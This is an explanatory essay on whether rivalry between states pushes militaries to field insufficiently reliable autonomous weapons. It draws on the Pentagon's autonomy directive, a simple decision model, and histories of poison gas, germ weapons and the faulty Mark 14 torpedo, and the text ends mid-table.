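# Whether military competition drives the fielding of insufficiently reliable autonomy

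## The question and the two opposing arguments

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons in the United States, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition covers some fairly old weapons, such as the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships that can track and shoot at incoming missiles on its own once a sailor switches it to that mode. Analysts disagree about how rivalry between states affects newer autonomous weapons. Some argue that it pushes armed forces to field autonomy before it is reliable. Others reply that militaries insist on weapons that work because soldiers depend on them. There is a similar dispute about whether competition leads frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to cut testing.

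The problem is easiest to see in a small attack drone of the sort Ukrainian pilots steer by live video. In the last kilometre before the target, enemy jamming (radio interference that cuts a drone's control link, video link or satellite navigation) breaks the connection. The drone will then probably miss unless it has terminal guidance, meaning on-board steering that can take it over the last stretch of flight to a target that a person has usually already chosen. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that armies fighting under heavy jamming cannot do without drones with terminal guidance.

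Suppose the software sometimes locks on to the wrong vehicle. The army can field it this month anyway, or it can spend half a year working on the fault. During that time its pilots would keep losing drones to jamming, and the enemy, who has the same problem, might finish first.

The Pentagon's classification of the drone also depends on how much the drone decides for itself. If the pilot picks a particular truck and the software only homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the software searches for anything that matches a library of permitted targets, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive counts a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank, as a target that an operator has selected.

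### The two arguments

The argument for concern is that competition can lead militaries to field autonomous systems before testing them enough. For example, two armies are testing guidance software, and neither can see the other's results. Each knows it will suffer if the other fields a working version first. A planner who has to guess at the rival's progress may use a worst-case estimate, which sets the rival's capability near the highest level the evidence allows, and shorten the trials to match. The rival's planners learn of the early fielding and shorten theirs. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side cuts testing or safety because it expects its rival to do so. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, does not think military AI is an arms race in the usual sense, because spending on it is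 too small, but he argues that a mistaken belief in a race is enough to cause this outcome.

This is a variant of the security dilemma, a situation in which steps one state takes for its own security make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Scharre takes the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who set it out in 1978. The ordinary security dilemma may leave both states with more weapons and no more safety, and the version that concerns testing also makes the weapons less reliable.

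The opposing argument is that militaries themselves want reliable weapons. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," Horowitz told Schneider, adding that commanders and operators have strong reasons to get it right because their lives depend on the equipment. He regards an unsafe weapon as by definition one that works badly, so a military gains little by trading safety for effectiveness. A drone that dives on the wrong truck, for example, is lost without hitting its target. Rivalry should then raise the demand for reliability, because equipment failures are worst when the enemy is dangerous. Officials who want speed also stress reliability. In an October 2026 letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, two leaders of the Pentagon's autonomy programme promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper."

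Scharre grants that militaries want systems they can trust and control, and Horowitz allows that some militaries other than the American one may be cause for concern. They disagree about whether competitive pressure or the desire for trustworthy systems prevails when the two conflict.

### Reliability, and two ways to fail

Engineers use "reliable" more narrowly than ordinary speakers do, to describe the probability that a system does what it is meant to do for a stated time under stated conditions. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their systems, uses the same elements in its definition for electronic parts. For the drone, performance might mean striking the vehicle the pilot chose, and the time might be a fifteen-minute flight. The conditions would have to include jamming, because the same drone can have an excellent score if jamming is left out.

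Most of the difficulty comes from the operating conditions. NAVSEA's typical examples are temperature, humidity, shock and vibration, which don't adapt to defeat a part as an enemy does. The Pentagon's directive therefore requires autonomous weapons to function "against adaptive adversaries", and it lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. By that definition, a drone that loses its link because of enemy jamming has failed, even if every part of it worked. Software that has learned from examples can also be brittle, meaning it tends to fail abruptly in conditions that differ from those of its training or testing. Test and evaluation, the trials and analysis a military uses to decide whether a system works and is safe to field, can measure reliability only in the conditions that the testers thought to include.

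A weapon can fail in two ways. In a mission failure, it does not achieve its intended effect, as when a soldier throws a hand grenade and it does not explode. In an unintended engagement, it strikes people or objects its operators did not mean to strike, including their own side. This happens if the fuze burns too fast and the grenade kills the thrower, or if it goes off among bystanders. Changes that make one kind of failure less likely can make the other more likely. For example, a fuze that is harder to set off protects the thrower but may leave more duds.

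The directive addresses the same trade-off. It calls for designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. These definitions date from January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, so the official wording may change.

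### Sufficient compared with what, and for whom

An "acceptable level" of reliability depends on who accepts it and what it is compared with. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that the question "is this system reliable?" seldom has a useful answer, because reliability is a matter of degree and depends on the task and the user. Wood argues for comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones, rather than the machine alone with the human alone. Horowitz similarly asks whether a new system is at least as good as the existing weapon.

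On this view, whether the drone is reliable enough depends on the alternative. Guidance that finds the right vehicle six times in ten looks poor compared with a pilot who has a clear video link, but very good compared with one whose screen has gone blank. It may also look good to people living along the road if the commander would otherwise shell the whole road. If he would otherwise hold his fire, the drone leaves them worse off, however much it helps the pilot.

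Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from mixing up whether competition lowered a military's reliability threshold with whether the weapon it fielded was insufficiently reliable. The race-to-the-bottom argument is a causal claim, which implies that a military accepts less reliability than it would have without a rival. That can be true even of a weapon that is better than anything else its soldiers have. If rivalry leads an army at war to field a drone it would have rejected in peacetime, the army has lowered its threshold, but the decision may be sound. To show that competition drives the fielding of *insufficiently* reliable autonomy, one has to show both that the threshold fell because of the rival and that the weapon was worse than the available alternative for the people it affected.

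### A decision model with invented numbers

An example with made-up numbers shows how far the best choice depends on what a military expects of its rival. A military can field a weapon now with reliability r = 0.6, or wait and field it with reliability R = 0.9. It gains 100 points each time the weapon works and loses an average of 50 each time it fails, for the harm to its own forces (most failures do little harm, but a few kill the crew). If it waits, there is a chance p that the rival fields first, in which case it loses a further 90 points because for a time it has nothing to answer with.

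Fielding now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 − 90p = 85 − 90p.

| What the military expects and counts | Field now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival fields first with probability 10% | 40 | 76 | Wait |
| Probability 50% | 40 | 40 | Either |
| Probability 70% | 40 | 22 | Field now |
| Probability 70%, and each failure also costs third parties 80 | 8 | 14 | Wait |

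The weapon is the same in the first and third rows, but a different guess about the rival reverses the decision. If both sides reason this way, they both field at 0.6 and get 40 points when each thinks the other is likely to go early, but both wait and get 85 when each is confident that the other will wait. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to wait if it can trust the other to do so. Worst-case estimates therefore matter a great deal to the race argument, because overstating p can produce the haste that the estimate was meant to guard against.

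The last row adds harm to third parties, such as civilians near the target, who have no say in the decision. Suppose each failure does them 80 points of harm. A military that counts this harm does better to wait, even with a 70% chance that the rival goes first, while one that leaves it out fields the weapon. Fielding early is the better choice only when p exceeds (R − r) × (gain from success + own loss per failure + harm to others per failure) ÷ loss from coming second. With the invented figures, this threshold is 50% without harm to third parties and about 77% with it.

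In the same formula, the reliability argument is a claim that a failure does great harm to the military's own forces. If that harm is 200 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 100%, and the military waits even if it is nearly sure that the rival will not. Proponents of the two arguments can therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about how much a failure harms the side that fields the weapon and how much harm comes from being second.

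The loss from waiting is also a concern in actual policy. In a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

The model assumes that planners know r and R. Scharre points out that accident rates for a technology still in development are unknown, and a hurried programme cuts the tests meant to measure them. The model also assumes that only waiting improves the weapon. If early use teaches lessons that no trial could, fielding now is worth more than 40, and the rival is no longer the only reason for haste.

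### Four questions to put to a case

Nobody can directly observe p or the true harm from a failure, so we have to use the historical record as indirect evidence. Four questions help identify the parts of that record that are relevant to the dispute.

1. Did fielding follow the rival's moves? The race argument predicts that a military hurries after a rival's advance, or after a report of one. Haste alone proves little, because deadlines at home produce it too. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Its testers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash which killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline.

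2. Were known defects accepted? A fault that nobody had found is evidence of thin testing at most. A fault that appears in a test report, followed by an order to field the weapon anyway, is evidence about priorities.

3. Were standards lowered? The comparison is with what the same military demanded of similar weapons earlier, or in calmer times. Standards can fall in practice while the text stays the same. Under the 2023 directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but in cases of urgent military need the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had the text itself in mind when he asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or compresses testing.

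4. Who bore the failures? If the weapon's own crews died of its faults, the reliability argument predicts repairs, complaints or refusal. If the harm fell on civilians, or on troops far from the people who made the decision, the pressure to fix it should be weaker. Horowitz himself remarks that the incentives acting on soldiers in the field do not necessarily reach senior leaders.

The answers are stronger evidence together than separately. A yes to the first question shows only that militaries watch one another. If a military hurried because of a rival but fixed each fault as it found it, competition shortened the schedule but did not reduce reliability. The race argument needs evidence that the military hurried in response to a rival and that it also accepted known faults or relaxed its standards. The argument is strongest where others bore the consequences.

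### What the record leaves out

Even good answers come from a skewed sample. A weapon rejected at the design stage leaves a memo at most, while a weapon that reached the troops leaves contracts, manuals and accident reports. Suppose, to invent figures again, that an army considers twenty autonomous weapons, rejects twelve early as untrustworthy and fields eight, six of them with serious known faults. A historian who finds records of only the eight will conclude that three-quarters of the army's autonomous weapons went into service defective. The army would also be right to say that it rejects most bad ideas. The missing records make militaries look more reckless than they are.

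Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides failures among the weapons that did get built. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies its directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the more than 300 Pentagon projects that use AI. Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). These figures do not show that anyone fielded a defective weapon, since careful teams should identify risks and some of the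 projects were at an early stage. The survey was also small and relied on what the officials chose to report.

There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out. They also vary with the age of the case because archives open slowly. Test reports on a weapon from the 1940s may be public while those on a drone now in service are not, so a lack of reported failures is weak evidence that a recent weapon is reliable. Sometimes even the army that fired the weapon cannot tell how it performed. When a drone flies into heavy jamming and does not come back, its operators may never learn whether the software chose the wrong target, lost the right one, or never switched on.

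## Poison gas and germ weapons, 1915 to 1992

Armies had trouble finding out how their own weapons performed long before drones. In October 1914 German gunners fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, in northern France. The British never suspected a chemical attack, and German intelligence could not determine what effect the shells had (Heller, *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, 1984). The German high command continued to pursue gas weapons anyway.

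Poison gas and biological weapons are a fair test of the claim that militaries avoid weapons they cannot control. In 1915, soldiers could not control where the wind carried a gas cloud after they released it, and nobody can recall an infection. Both weapons can harm people the attacker never meant to reach, including the attacker's own troops. If the claim is true, armies should have refused such weapons or abandoned them after bad experiences.

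### Gas in the First World War

Germany's interest in gas came partly from fear of France. The French army had used tear-gas grenades in August 1914, to no effect, and Allied newspapers ran stories about turpinite, a new French explosive said to give off deadly fumes. Then some German soldiers suffocated during a French bombardment. Their deaths alarmed the Germans even though a medical team concluded that the men had breathed carbon monoxide in their dugout. Heller writes only that such episodes "may have spurred" German scientists. Scharre, who cites him in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, drops the "may". He presents gas as a case of the security dilemma, in which German fears helped introduce a weapon that increased suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant advantage.

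Heller's caution seems right, because the Germans had other motives. Replacing some of the TNT in the 1914 shells with an irritant saved explosive. Above all, the armies were stuck in trenches, and ordinary shells had not ended the stalemate.

The early gas shells kept failing. In January 1915 the Germans fired 18,000 of them at the Russians at Bolimów in cold weather. The shells had little or no effect, and the Russians beat back the attack that followed. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, the Germans instead released chlorine and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. Troops fled in panic, and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners. The high command had gone ahead with this method even though Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a senior commander on the Western Front, worried that the Allies would gain more from gas than Germany would, because the wind there usually blows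 from the west.

The Allies decided to retaliate with gas without much study. French military and political leaders agreed to do so within 48 hours. The British cabinet took several meetings but approved gas without any analysis of how well it worked. Sir John French, the British commander in France, told the war secretary that the most effective precaution would be to use the Germans' own weapon against them.

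Britain first used poison gas on 25 September 1915 at Loos, in northern France. General Douglas Haig, who planned the attack, had doubts about its place and date, which the French had pressed on the British. After watching a successful gas trial, he decided that the attack should not go ahead without gas, because he expected heavy losses and little progress otherwise. On the day, the air was almost still. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the gas troops, wrote in his diary that the wind was "very unfavourable for a gas attack but the battle could not be postponed".

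The gas helped two divisions advance on the right of the line. Elsewhere it lingered or drifted back over the British trenches, and leaking equipment and poor training made matters worse. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives 2,632 British casualties from British gas, and another count gives 2,639 for the first three days. Both give seven deaths.

The small number of deaths helps explain why the army kept using gas. The British suffered 59,000 casualties in three weeks at Loos. Their own gas caused fewer than one in twenty of these, and almost all of those men survived. A commander who expected an attack to go worse without gas had little reason to give it up. Two of the four test questions have fairly clear answers here. Britain took up gas because Germany had, and Foulkes's troops released it in conditions he knew to be bad, though he was unable to wait because of an allied timetable, not a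 new German advance.

The British repaired the leaks and kept releasing gas clouds. They made 150 of the 220 or so cloud attacks of the war, because the wind suited them, as Rupprecht had feared. All sides also looked for methods that depended less on the weather, and according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, artillery and mortars came to deliver most of the gas. Gas shells were a negligible share of artillery ammunition in 1915, but by the Armistice they made up about half of what German guns fired and a quarter of what British guns fired. All the main armies planned to use more in 1919. Gas killed or injured roughly 496,000 people from France, Germany, Britain and the United States alone.

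Armies still could not fully control gas. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, lingered on the ground and could injure soldiers on either side days later. Results were also hard to measure, and Foulkes had no evidence about the effects of more than half of the attacks his men made.

Armies accepted gas when they could barely control it, then worked hard to control it. Proponents of the reliability argument are right that soldiers wanted control, but in this case gaining more of it made gas more useful, and the armies used more gas.

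### Why the armies in Europe did not use gas in the Second World War

After that experience most governments expected gas in the next war. They had promised in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use it first, and Britain and Germany repeated the promise when war broke out in 1939, but they also prepared for gas warfare on a large scale. Germany and its Western enemies then fought for more than five years without a gas war. Nazi Germany did, however, murder Jews and others with gas in its death camps.

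According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, historians usually combine three causes: fear of retaliation, revulsion backed by public opinion and the treaty, and unprepared armed forces. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro added a fourth in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the armed forces' beliefs about how to fight.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint in using gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1936 and Japan used it in China, both against enemies with little ability to retaliate. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, reports that Western leaders always saw enemy use as the trigger for using gas themselves, and that the Axis states knew their enemies had it. The threat became explicit in 1942, when Stalin feared a German gas attack and Churchill promised him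 that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Russians. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, partly because they had no way to check any Soviet claim of an attack.

But some armed forces also refrained from using gas when they faced no threat of retaliation. The United States did not use it on Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where Price and Tannenwald think it would have been enormously effective. They also list Korea, Vietnam, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as cases of restraint. The Afghan example is doubtful because, as Heller noted at the time, refugees reported Soviet gas attacks. The Pacific example is harder to dismiss. In 1942 Britain worried that retaliating for Japan's use of gas in China would expose India to attack. By 1944 that danger had passed, but the British chiefs of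 staff still refused to accept evidence that Japan had used gas. Fear of retaliation also did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities.

Poor readiness is a better explanation for the early years of World War II than for the later ones. According to *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000), many of Germany's newest chemical agents were not in usable form when the war began. Quick victories with conventional weapons and a shortage of raw materials then made gas a lower priority. By 1943, however, the Allies were shipping mustard bombs to Italy in case Germany began a gas war. Low readiness also needs explaining, because armies that want a weapon usually prepare to use it.

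Legro argues that the British and German armies did not want gas. British officers remembered that it had let civilian chemists interfere, given special companies privileges and complicated the battlefield. The British air force preferred to fill its bombers with explosives and incendiaries. German doctrine relied on fast movement and on junior commanders making their own decisions, but gas clogged supply lines and needed central control.

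He tests this idea with accidents. Surprise gave a gas attack a large advantage, so two sides that feared and mistrusted each other should have treated any release of gas as the start of a gas war. The commanders on both sides did the opposite in the incidents Legro collected:

| Incident | What the commanders did |
|---|---|
| September 1939: Polish defenders use mustard gas at a bridge at Jasło and kill several German soldiers | The Germans assume that the Polish high command did not order it, and the army chief of staff stops the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda |
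| Summer 1941: German units report five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers have mustard gas wounds | German leaders find too little "objective" evidence and let the matter drop |
| December 1943: German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas at Bari, in Italy | The Allies censor the news, and later prepare a statement that they will use gas only if the enemy does so first |
| Allied landing at Anzio, in Italy: a German shell hits an Allied store, and gas drifts towards the German lines | The Allied commander tells his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believes him |
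| April 1945: an accident at a German depot contaminates the surrounding twenty kilometres | Nobody escalates |

Bombing, unlike gas warfare, escalated after an accident. On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. The British air force had believed in strategic bombing since the 1920s and had been lobbying to start it. Legro thinks this is why a small accident led to escalation in the air, while the deaths at Bari, which he puts at some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, did not lead to a gas war.

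This comparison is the best evidence in the dispute, because the governments and the mistrust between them were the same in both cases. Its weakness is that prejudice against a weapon can look much like a sound judgment that it is useless. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on a history blog, argues that the judgment was sound because chemical weapons do not work with the way modern armies fight. In 1939, however, British planners expected chemical troops to do more in the next war than they had in the last.

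Price and Tannenwald argue that the dislike of gas arose because governments had set it apart from other weapons as illegitimate, which kept armies from ever treating it as ordinary equipment. They say the special dread of gas retaliation depends on the same taboo, because incendiary bombing was also very destructive and nobody gave it up. In the American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, Price traces the taboo to successful campaigning for legal bans, fear for civilians, a growing tradition of non-use, lucky timing and power politics.

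A taboo cannot be the whole explanation either. Between the wars, governments had also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, but neither limit lasted. Ordinary soldiers were also less shocked by gas than a taboo would suggest. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, in which up to 91% supported using chemical weapons against Japan. Only 24% wanted to use them first, while 67% favoured them only in retaliation, which was also Allied policy. Training that exposed men to tear gas made them less willing to use chemical weapons, so some aversion may have come from personal experience.

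The explanations are compatible. Fear of retaliation made each side wary of using gas first, and the treaty gave both a clear limit to observe. The armed forces' dislike of gas kept accidents from becoming a pretext for using it. Lack of control matters mainly in this last explanation, and the problem had changed since Loos. Generals in 1940 worried less about gas blowing back on their men than about it slowing an advance and tying them to central planning. They could do without it because they had tanks and aircraft.

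### The American renunciation of 1969

Lack of control was much more prominent in the official case against biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give them up, dispose of its stocks and limit research to defence. He described the weapons' consequences as massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and warned of global epidemics. In the same announcement he kept chemical weapons for retaliation, promising only not to use lethal gas first. This difference suggests that he meant the reason he gave, because a gas cloud disperses, while an epidemic can outlast the war and reach the country that started it.

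Nixon also gave up little with this decision. Historians point out that American nuclear weapons could already threaten an enemy's population faster and more predictably than germ weapons could. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. American officials also worried that their programme would encourage poorer states to seek a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which would have eroded the nuclear powers' advantage.

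Politics also played a part. Many people at home and abroad objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve-agent trial, and in 1969 Britain proposed a treaty against germ weapons.

It is hard to separate lack of control from low military value as motives, because a weapon that may infect the attacker's own population has low military value for that reason. Nuclear weapons offer a little evidence that lack of control was enough to rule out a weapon only when the country could do without it. Their fallout also drifts on the wind and harms people far from the target, but the United States kept them because it thought it needed them.

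### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

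Both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, and infections were equally hard for both to control, so neither factor explains why the United States ended its germ weapons programme while the Soviet Union expanded its own. One difference was what each believed about the other. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. If Soviet leaders also disbelieved it, a worst-case estimate of an American programme that had in fact ended helped keep the Soviet one going. However, Alibek had reasons to present his career in that light, and the leaders may instead have seen a chance to get ahead in a field the Americans had left.

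Secrecy was another difference. American journalists could report on the dead sheep in Utah, and members of Congress could question the army about them. The families in Sverdlovsk had only the official explanation that contaminated meat was to blame. The failure killed Soviet citizens, but the people who ran the programme did not have to answer for it, so they faced little pressure to stop.

The difficulty of controlling gas and germ weapons explains only part of the restraint. In the First World War it led armies to improve their equipment but did not restrain them. In the Second it helped make gas unattractive to generals, but fear of retaliation and reluctance to break the rule against first use probably mattered more. It had the most influence in 1969, when the United States could give up germ weapons and still threaten the same enemies with more dependable weapons. The Soviet Union also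 had more dependable weapons but kept its germ weapons, so having a good substitute did not guarantee restraint.

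## Torpedoes, fuzes and the two kinds of weapon failure, 1941 to 2023

The troops at Loos could see that they did not control their gas, but American submarine crews went to war in December 1941 with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that the Navy believed to be dependable and that often did not work. A gyroscope held its course, an automatic control regulated its depth, and a sensor set off the warhead. The captain chose the target, but nobody could correct the torpedo once it had left the tube, much as nobody can correct a drone that has lost its link to the pilot.

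### The faults of the Mark 14

The torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than crews set it, so it often passed under its target. Its designers had moved the depth control towards the tail, where the flow of water gave it a false pressure reading. The depth recorder at the Navy's test range in Newport, Rhode Island, also took its reading from a badly chosen point and had the same error, so the two devices agreed. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets to check their depth, but the staff discounted the results when they differed from the recorder's. This account comes from *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the Navy's official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for its weapons.

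Thrift made the problem worse. A torpedo cost about $10,000, so testers wanted every one back. They replaced the warhead with a practice head that brought the torpedo to the surface at the end of its run, but the practice head became less realistic as the Bureau made the real warhead heavier. Fleet exercises did not help, because crews set practice shots to pass under the target ship and nobody measured how far under. In 1938 a destroyer command practising off California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned. Many surfaced with mud on their noses after hitting the bottom in 90 feet of water. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

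The Mark 6 exploder, which set off the warhead, also had faults. After the First World War, navies protected the sides of their ships better, so the Bureau wanted a torpedo that would burst under the keel. The Mark 6 was designed to do this by detecting the ship's effect on the Earth's magnetic field. In May 1926 a torpedo with the new exploder sank an old submarine on the first shot, and the Bureau made no other destructive test of it before the war. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, counts two live shots, one of which failed. Most later trials were in the same magnetic latitude, although the field varies around the world. The Bureau also kept the exploder so secret that until the summer of 1941 the fleet had only a lookalike without the magnetic feature.

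In combat the Mark 6 often detonated too early. On 9 April 1943 the submarine USS Tunny launched ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. According to *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), seven would have hit but exploded before reaching their targets, and only one carrier was damaged.

The exploder also had a contact mechanism for direct hits, in which the firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. A hard, square hit pressed the pin against its guides and kept it from striking properly, so a square hit was more likely to fail than a glancing one. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but the torpedoes then became faster and the spring was no longer strong enough.

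While torpedoes ran far below their targets, crews had no reason to suspect the exploder, and early explosions then hid the duds. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the southwest Pacific, ordered his own net tests. By then Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes. On 1 August the Bureau told the fleet about the ten-foot error. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, head of the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to disconnect the magnetic feature, though the official history dates the order a month later.

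Duds remained a problem. In July 1943 the USS Tinosa crippled a very large Japanese tanker and then kept hitting it without an explosion. *Torpedoes* counts 15 shots and 12 claimed hits, with explosions only from the first two salvos. The captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where Lockwood, by then in charge of submarines there, had his men fire other torpedoes into a cliff and drop dummy warheads onto steel plates until they found the jammed pin. Crews aimed for glancing hits until new parts arrived in the autumn, about 21 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

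### Whether the war caused the unreliability

The war exposed most of these faults. The Bureau had begun work on the Mark 6 in 1922 and had 19 years of peace in which to test it. The official history blames small budgets, unrealistic trials, secrecy and the Bureau's confidence in its own work. Admiral William Blandy, who headed the Bureau during the war, wrote to Newport that much of its work after a year and a half of fighting "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even on peacetime funds.

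In 1939 Newport reported that the torpedo's magnetic exploder was going off early for reasons it could not explain. A visiting physicist found four causes within about a week and told the Bureau that the engineers were not running proper tests. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. It had a clear warning and dealt with it badly, but it seems to have believed that it had solved the problem, so the Navy did not quite field the torpedo in spite of known defects either.

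War did cause some unreliability through shortage and haste. Torpedoes were scarce, so the Navy told captains to use only the magnetic exploder and fire only one torpedo at each target, according to Matthews. The shortage gave commanders a reason to keep a device that their crews already distrusted. At a new factory in Forest Park, Illinois, a lack of cadmium led the makers to plate the insides of Mark 15 destroyer torpedoes with zinc. The zinc corroded, clogged the water strainers and stopped engines, and the Bureau had to recall torpedoes mid-war. The official history describes the Mark 15 as fairly reliable before the rush.

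Proponents of the reliability argument can cite the fixes, which all followed complaints from crews whose lives depended on the weapon. But the repairs took nearly two years, and the Bureau at first blamed the captains, some of whom lost their commands. The Bureau's officers did not go on patrol, and the evidence they received was poor. An early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope, and estimates of how often it happened differed. Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. In mid-1943 a report from the Pacific submarine command listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. Captains who had disconnected the magnetic exploder against orders also overstated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes.

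Wood argues that the reliability of weapons in general depends partly on the user. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their shots, while others in the same waters with the same equipment managed less than 10%. The Bureau had some reason to suspect human error, but it could have settled the matter much earlier by firing a few torpedoes at a steel plate.

Rivalry can also lead to more testing, as it did in Japan's navy. Its leaders expected the American fleet to outnumber theirs, so they worked from the early 1920s until 1935 on the Type 93, a torpedo that burned its fuel in compressed oxygen and had a far longer range than American ones. They fired it repeatedly at real target ships, and it was reliable in battle. But it was also more dangerous to the ships that carried it. Britain and the United States had given up on oxygen torpedoes because of the danger, while Japan continued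 despite several accidental explosions. Cox reports that the cruiser Mikuma was fatally damaged when her own torpedoes exploded at the Battle of Midway.

### The loss of USS Tang

On the night of 24 October 1944, the submarine USS Tang was attacking a convoy off the coast of China when she fired her last torpedo, a Mark 18, a newer type than the Mark 14. It broke the surface, curved left and came back in a circle. Commander Richard O'Kane called for emergency power to get clear, but the torpedo struck the boat near the stern about 20 seconds after launch, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang I (SS-306)*. *USS Tang (SS 306)*, by Commander Submarine Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet, lists 78 dead. O'Kane and eight others survived.

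This single shot was both a mission failure and an unintended engagement. The same thing had probably happened before with fewer witnesses, and in March 1944 a circling torpedo of unknown type had sunk the USS Tullibee. The Mark 14 also circled, and Cox writes that the Navy never completely solved this problem, although it fixed the faults that made the torpedo miss or fail to explode. One reason may be that failures to sink ships happened on almost every patrol, while no American submarine is known to have been sunk by a circling Mark 14.

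The Mark 6 had a safety mechanism, a small turbine that turned as the torpedo moved through the water and armed the warhead after 450 yards. This protected the submarine from an explosion soon after launch, but not from a torpedo that armed and then turned back. The Bureau suggested lengthening the arming run to 700 yards to reduce early explosions, but the Pacific commanders did not accept this. Another safety device, meant to keep nearby explosions from setting the torpedo off, sometimes kept the exploder from working at all, and the Navy had it disconnected. According to the reference site NavWeaps, after the war the Navy wanted its next general-purpose torpedo, the Mark 35, to have a feature that would stop it from turning back on the vessel that launched it.

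### Separate limits for the two failures

American weapons now have to meet separate requirements for safety and for mission success. The military standard for fuzes, the parts that set off a munition's explosive, is MIL-STD-1316. It allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze will arm or fire before its arming sequence is deliberately started. It also requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical forces. In an artillery shell, for example, one may release only under the shock of firing and the other only when the shell spins.

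A second safety feature makes a complete failure much rarer. If each feature fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Firing shells is not a practical way to confirm this rate, because testers would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it is below one in a million. By contrast, 100 shots give a fair idea of whether a missile usually works. Engineers therefore calculate the safety figure from tests of the parts, and the result depends on the features being independent. The depth control and the depth recorder at Newport shared the same error, although they looked like two separate checks.

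A broader standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards of every kind. Officials rate each hazard by the severity of the harm and by its probability over the life of the item. "Catastrophic" harm includes a death, and the standard offers the following probabilities as examples:

| Probability of the harm | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
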